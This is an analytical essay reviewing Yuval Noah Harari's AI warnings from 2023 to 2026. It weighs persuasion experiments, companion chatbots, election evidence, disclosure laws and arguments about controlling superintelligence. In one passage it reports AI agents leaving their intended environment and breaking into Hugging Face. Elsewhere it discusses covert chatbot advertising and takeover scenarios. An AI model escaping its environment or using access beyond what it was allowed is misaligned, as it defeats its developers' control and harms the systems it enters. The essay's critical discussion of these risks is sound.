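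Hidden influence may be easier in shopping, because a shopper has usually asked for a recommendation already and the chatbot doesn't have to change the subject. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, report that many participants in their research on covert advertising felt the AI had affected their decisions.

Knowing that they are talking to a machine does not protect people much either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with participants about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw no point in disputing it. Harari would also have told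 them that arguing with an AI is pointless, but believing this seems to have made them easier to persuade.

Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them helps more than telling them it is a bot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing this intent reduced the chatbot's effect on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A law against fake people, which Harari favours, would therefore omit the more useful disclosure if it only required chatbots to be labelled as AI.

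### Companions

Harari expected AI to gain influence mainly by befriending people. He returned to this idea in a later New York Times essay, "What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?" His greatest concern in that essay, according to apicciano in *Yuval Noah Harari asks*, was AI that pretends to be human.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI examined whether talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, and the researchers randomly assigned them to type or speak and to discuss certain kinds of topics. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so it is unclear whether heavier use caused these differences or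 resulted from them. People who seek out an app designed to act as a girlfriend or boyfriend may also react differently from people using a general assistant like ChatGPT.

Fang's results concern use and loneliness. Harari's claim also requires that attachment to a chatbot change what people believe, which the study did not measure. The persuasion experiments offer slight evidence that warmth matters less than he thought. When Hackenburg's team slowed the AI down to human speed, its partners' ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points, while their sense that it understood them fell by only about 7. But those partners had met the AI only a few minutes earlier, and the researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

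To test the claim properly, researchers would have to give some people an AI companion that expresses political opinions and others one that doesn't, and follow both groups for a year or more. Even then, they would learn only about individuals, not about a generation in which many of the people someone meets also have a companion.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Harari's co-authors, Harris and Raskin, made a stronger prediction about 2024 than he did. The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right* quotes their warning that "2024 will be the last human election", after which the side with more computing power would win.

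In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, drawn from a collection by WIRED. They found that half involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Foreign propagandists also had little success. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of reach. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A collection of known cases will miss successful deceptions that nobody spotted, and it leaves out private conversations with chatbots, which were closer to what worried Harari.

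By the 2026 midterms the tools were much better. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. I think this is weak evidence, because parties lose for many reasons and the advertisements may have kept Republicans from losing by more.

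 They were also broadcasts, whereas the experiments found that AI's strength lies in conversation.

A few campaigns have used AI to hold text conversations with voters, to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). One campaign got a reply from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted, according to Tadepalli. If everyone who replied moved by 13 points, as in Hackenburg's experiments, the average shift among all the targeted voters would be about 0.2 points, fading to about 0.03 after several months. Both estimates are on the high side, because most of those who replied didn't stay in the conversation for long.

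Election results are a poor guide to slow cultural change. If AI gradually made every American voter more cynical, neither party would necessarily gain, and researchers would have no comparable population without chatbots to measure the change against.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

Many researchers think the low reply rate is normal, since it is harder to get people to read and share falsehoods than to write them. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. David Rand, who worked on both the Science and the Nature experiments, agrees that chatbots persuade only people who engage with them first, which AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) calls a high bar. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*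 that experiments usually skip this step and study "enforced exposure", in which participants have to sit through the message.

Simon also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of that size is useful to a campaign, but it is hardly enough to end human politics.

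False beliefs promoted by AI may also spread poorly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. But arguing for the theory had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguing against it had a large positive effect. Harari's argument depends on people passing on the AI's stories, so this result weakens his case more than the fading of individual opinions does. However, a mock post in an experiment is only a rough substitute for years of gossip.

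Defenders of Harari can reply that a conversation is different from a broadcast. In the *Science* experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message. The *Science* experiments probably deserve more weight because they were very large and used newer models.

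The better reply is that hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot by choice every week, so the difficulty of getting people to talk to one limits political campaigns and foreign propagandists much more than AI companies. Hackenburg and his co-authors also raise the possibility that power could shift to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. The eight-week experiment suggests that a company could not secretly change users' views much on a single policy, and users who noticed open campaigning could switch to another assistant.

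### The 2028 race

The op-ed also predicted that by 2028, "the U.S. presidential race might no longer be run by humans." According to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that tracks predictions, Harari put this less dramatically in 2024, saying that in the 2028 election "AIs will already play a bigger role than humans". The site lists the forecast as open, which is right, since the election is still two years away.

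If "run by" means that an AI stands for office, the prediction will fail, because the US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35. AI-centred candidacies in other elections have mostly done poorly. *Synthetic political actors* lists several, including AI Steve, which received 179 votes, and VIC, which received 327. The exception is Japan's Team Mirai, which grew out of a candidacy called AI Anno. It won 11 seats in the House of Representatives in 2026, but its members of parliament are human.

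A more reasonable reading is that AI will make most of a campaign's decisions about whom to contact, what to tell them and where to spend money. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI to make advertisements and answer texts, but not to make most of these decisions. Given how quickly AI agents are improving, a campaign could plausibly hand over much of this decision-making by 2028, with a human manager still signing off on it. Harari's claim about a "bigger role" would then be almost impossible to settle, since he gave no way to measure the size of a role.

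## How have his warnings and proposals changed since 2023?

In April 2023, Harari wanted chatbots to identify themselves as AI. By October 2025, he was backing a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. His main fear also changed, from AI harming public debate to people losing control of AI.

### From a label to a prohibition

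In his Frontiers Forum talk, Harari said the first rule he would make is that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. Three months later, at the United Nations summit in Geneva, he called for prison terms for those who make fake people and for executives whose platforms tolerate them. He argued that governments punish counterfeiters severely because fake money would destroy trust in real money, and that fake people would do the same to society. He also wanted the law to set a minimum for what AI companies spend on safety.

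Fake people are harder to police than fake money, because a bank can test a suspicious note without learning anything about the customer, while a platform can only be sure that an account is human by checking on its owner. Executives who faced prison would probably demand identity documents from everybody, which would remove a lot of bots but also the anonymity that dissidents rely on.

In May 2024 Harari, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in the journal Science. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

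*Nexus*, which came out that September, is more about institutions than particular rules. Its central idea is the self-correcting mechanism, which Harari explained to Klein (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion*. Liberalism assumes that people make mistakes, he said, so it includes ways to fix them, such as elections, independent courts and a free press. The US Constitution is openly the work of people and includes a procedure for amending it. The Ten Commandments are presented as the word of God and have no such procedure, so believers can't amend the one that takes slavery for granted. In *Nexus*, Harari applies this idea to AI by calling for well-staffed public bodies that can spot new dangers as they appear, since nobody can list them all in advance.

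Harari seems to have recognised that self-correction only works if people survive a mistake and can still undo it. In September 2025 he signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, such as pass for human. He said he signed because people may not get the chance to learn from their mistakes with AI.

A month later he signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Harari commented that superintelligence would probably "break the very operating system of human civilization" and was "completely unnecessary". This was a stronger warning than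 in 2023, when he said that AI had hacked that operating system.

The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a much lower threshold than "essentially all". A model could reach one threshold years before the other, and a lab can't be certain before training whether a new model will reach either. Margaret Mitchell's complaint about "more powerful than GPT-4" therefore applies here too. The release also describes public support carelessly. FLI's poll found that 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Tegmark said that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by counting everyone outside the 5 percent who supported unregulated development.

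### What the law requires

Harari's first proposal is now largely law in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect, though those with generators already on the market got a few extra months to comply. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

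California had a disclosure law before Harari called for one. Since 2019 it has banned the use of bots to mislead people about the bots' artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A newer California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could take it for human. They must also remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours.

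None of these laws imposes a prison term for making a fake person. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The larger gap is that disclosure rules mostly affect companies that want to obey the law. A foreign propagandist running a downloaded model will ignore them. Harari's 2023 proposal to hold platforms responsible was better suited to that problem, whether or not prison terms are justified.

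### From persuasion to paperwork

At Davos in January 2026, Harari still based his warning on AI's use of language. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) reports his prediction that AI will take over everything made of words, including law, books and religion. In 2023 he had expected AI to gain power by influencing people, who would then vote or act, but by 2026 he expected it to make the decisions itself.

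He put this most clearly in *The next 50 years*, a public conversation from the middle of the year. He said AI will take over through "the AI bureaucrats", not killer robots in the streets. He argued that people, who run the world through banks, courts and administrations, aren't very good at it and have kept control only because other animals, such as horses, are even worse. An AI, he said, can remember every law in a country, which no lawyer can. Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, which describes his 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford, lists bank loans, university admissions, prison sentences and military strikes among the decisions at stake.

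This is a better argument than the one from 2023 because it doesn't depend on AI changing anyone's mind, so the finding that most persuasion fades within a year doesn't weaken it. It depends only on institutions handing over decisions because AI makes them faster and more cheaply. In the Oxford lecture, Harari also answered critics who say that AI only does well in narrow, artificial environments and would be helpless in a jungle. He replied that humans depend on a particular environment too, and that they are now filling the world with data much as ancient microbes filled the air with oxygen. But people still run the power stations and chip factories that AI's environment depends on.

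A bank can take loan decisions back from an AI as long as someone there still understands lending. But Harari expects AI to invent financial instruments that nobody can follow, as he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, in an August 2026 interview, according to the Russian translation in ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026). In his scenario, when markets crash, a president's advisers will know what the AI recommends but not why. Minton Beddoes asked whether people would then lose faith in the system, as they did in 2007 and 2008. Harari answered that trust moves from people to algorithms rather than vanishing, and he gave cryptocurrencies as an example. This is a poor example, because Bitcoin follows fixed rules that people wrote and makes no decisions, so it is a tool by his own definition.

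Matt Jones ended a series of public lectures called "AI as Overlord" by asking whether the overlord story now keeps people from noticing how AI is already changing them (Jones (2026), in *Forging Better Futures*). This criticism applies to Harari's talk of a takeover, but only partly to his warnings about AI bureaucrats, which concern undramatic dangers such as being refused a loan.

His main policy demand in 2026 concerned legal personhood for AIs. At Davos he asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and file lawsuits. Companies already have this status, as do some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India, but people make the decisions for all of them. An AI could run a company with no humans in it. In *The next 50 years* he said that Argentina's government had just announced plans to allow such companies.

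Refusing to grant AI legal personhood is a good idea because it keeps a human answerable for what an AI does. But refusal may not keep AI out of power, because a human director could sign whatever the AI decides. Harari's own example suggests this, since he says bots have acted as persons on social media for at least ten years, and no law ever recognised them.

By August, Harari was making more proposals, according to cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026). He wanted immediate bans on AI personhood and on AI that impersonates humans or pretends to be conscious. He also urged American voters to ask politicians before the midterms whether they would slow the AI race and stop companies from selling AI companions to children.

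In his Oxford lecture, Harari extended his argument about language to people's own thoughts. He said that machines will soon produce most of the words in people's heads, as they already produce most furniture (InternetUA, *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ*, 2026). He did not think this bad in itself, but he warned that people who identify with their thoughts will be controlled by whatever makes those thoughts, so they need to look for truth beyond words. In *HARARI’S 2030s* (2026), the philosopher Slavoj Žižek shares the premise that language is becoming an agent in its own right, but predicts that 2030 will be unrecognisable even to people who accept Harari's vision of it.

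The furniture comparison works against Harari here, because a factory-made chair does not control the person sitting in it. People have always got most of their ideas from others, including strangers who wrote books. Someone who picks up a thought from a machine is under its control only if the machine, or its owner, can keep choosing which thoughts that person has.

### How long is left?

When he wrote *Homo Deus*, Harari thought that machines surpassing humans might be hundreds of years away. In Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), he said that by March 2025 developers in the United States and China were telling him they could have human-level AI within five years, or even one. In the Economist interview he said that on present trends AI would probably surpass humans and take control within ten years, according to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси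 людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026). He was agreeing with a forecast by Elon Musk, but he denied that this was inevitable and said it was irresponsible for the head of a large AI company to talk as if it were.

Six weeks later, on 5 October, he was less specific. When the journalist Maria Ressa asked him during a joint appearance in London how much time was left to act, he said, "Nobody has any idea" (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026). His uncertainty is reasonable, but it means the ten-year figure is a guess about current trends and should not be treated as a deadline.

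Harari has become more optimistic about whether people are still in control of AI. In April 2023 he said nobody knew how to pull the plug any more. By September he thought there was still time to prevent the worst, according to Fortune (2023), which also quoted the Meta executive Nick Clegg calling the language models of the day "quite stupid". By 2026 far more capable systems were in use, which weakens Clegg's objection, yet Harari said that year that "right now, we are still in control". This is more accurate than his April 2023 claim, and more useful for someone who wants governments to act.

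### Has he changed his mind about pausing?

Ressa also asked whether AI development should stop or pause. "This is obviously not what we advocate," Harari replied, because AI can do a lot of good in medicine, transport and schools. He wanted people to use existing systems and not race to superintelligence. This is an odd thing to hear from someone who signed a letter with "Pause" in its title. But the three public appeals he has signed all leave existing systems alone:

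| Appeal | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Whatever governments agree is too dangerous | No end date |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

On this reading, he has always wanted to limit the most advanced systems and never opposed AI in general. This fits the letter's text, which ruled out a general pause, but fits his word "obviously" less well, since Ressa asked about pausing and he had signed a request for a pause. The limit has also moved a long way, because every leading model of 2026 is more powerful than GPT-4. The existing AIs he now recommends for hospitals and schools are therefore ones whose training the letter wanted to delay.

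The Statement is also stricter in that it has no end date. Stuart Russell, who also signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Yet it calls for a "prohibition", and a company that could not meet the two conditions would have to stop. Harari's answer in London makes most sense if he meant that he doesn't want to stop AI as a whole, since he does want to stop one kind of it, possibly for good.

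### Can an agent be a controllable tool?

In his comment on the Statement, Harari recommended "controllable AI tools", but almost everywhere else he insists that AI is not a tool. In El País's *AI could be a great manipulative psychopath* (2026), he defines a tool as something you fully control, like a knife, and an agent as something that makes decisions and invents things. An AI weapon on a drone, he says, could choose which building to hit and also invent a new weapon.

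In *The next 50 years* Harari says, "If it's not an agent, then it's not AI." By that definition, a controllable AI tool cannot exist. Without it, his two positions could almost be reconciled, because he could be describing what companies build and recommending that they build something else. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, comes close to being a tool. He may also have simply borrowed FLI's wording, since the press release speaks of "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems".

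His definition combines whether a system makes decisions with whether people can overrule them, but people can overrule some systems that make decisions. In the Oxford lecture he imagined a coffee machine that learns what its owner likes, and he counted it as an agent even though its owner can still unplug it. He also calls horses and cows agents, and people have controlled them for thousands of years. If he had asked for controllable agents, or for systems that make few decisions, there would be no contradiction.

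Recent evidence supports Harari's claim that AI, unlike a knife, can make decisions. In 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment their developers intended for them and broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that AI makes decisions its makers don't want. It is weaker evidence that they have lost control of it for good, because OpenAI could still respond by pausing parts of its frontier development.

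*Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, a newsletter from the company Electe, argues that the real agents are people acting through the machine. This is right about who should answer for the damage, but it is less convincing as a description of the break-in, because the AI agents were not supposed to leave their environment.

### Chickens, babies and wheat

In his most general argument for keeping away from superintelligence, Harari told the London audience that he knew of no case in history or evolution of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent. Chickens don't control humans, he said, and the gap between AI and humans will probably be at least as big.

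Hinton, who also signed the Statement, has named one candidate, a baby's control over its mother. A baby gets its way because evolution gave its mother a strong urge to look after it, which shows that a weaker party can do well if the stronger one cares about it. But AI developers would have to create that urge themselves, and the baby did not. Parasites are another candidate. One fungus, which has no brain, makes an ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws on a leaf before killing it. But this ability took a very long time to evolve, and the fungus couldn't make the ant do anything else.

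A third example is in *Sapiens*, where Harari wrote that wheat domesticated humans, rather than the reverse, by getting them to spend their days clearing fields and carrying water for it. Wheat can't give orders, so this isn't control in the ordinary sense, but it does show that the cleverer party can end up serving the less clever one.

Less intelligent people often control more intelligent ones. Stalin's police, for example, locked up some of the Soviet Union's best aircraft designers and made them design aircraft in prison. But the designers were only somewhat cleverer than their guards, and unlike an AI system, they had bodies and families that the state could threaten.

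Harari's own account of history is a bigger problem for the argument. At Davos he said that humans took over the world by using words to get millions of strangers to cooperate. If cooperation gave humans their power, the difference in intelligence between one human and one chicken explains only part of that power. He also told the story of Vortigern, a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost his country to them. Historians are unsure how much of the story is true, but the mercenaries in it are armed, organised and already inside the country, and no cleverer than the Britons. The story is a better warning about AI than the chicken comparison because a government can learn from it what to look out for.

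Evolution is also an imperfect comparison, because chickens did not design humans, choose what they learned or test them before releasing them. People do all of this with AI, so the lack of past examples may only mean that nothing has been in this position before. But designing something does not guarantee control of it. Natural selection, for example, shaped humans to reproduce, and they invented contraception. The argument is a good reason not to assume that control will be easy, but it can't show that control is impossible.

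Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks developers can keep control of AI. He and Harari debated how to control AI, and whether it could ever have agency, in a 2023 discussion arranged by The Economist. They met again in November 2026 for *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) in The Humanist Review, a Microsoft publication, to discuss whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to understand. In a 2025 essay, Suleyman had proposed "humanist superintelligence", his term for systems that far surpass people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but have little autonomy. He also opposes giving AI legal rights and building systems that seem conscious, so he and Harari agree on a good deal.

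Harari and Suleyman differ on whether anything that powerful would stay within its limits. Harari mocks Silicon Valley for promising to create a god that will be our slave. That criticism works against a system that can do everything, but a program could read scans better than any doctor without having goals of its own or being used outside the hospital. Harari's stronger reply to Suleyman, in *The next 50 years*, is that investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI because they expect agents. A company that sells systems with little autonomy will have to compete with companies whose systems have more.
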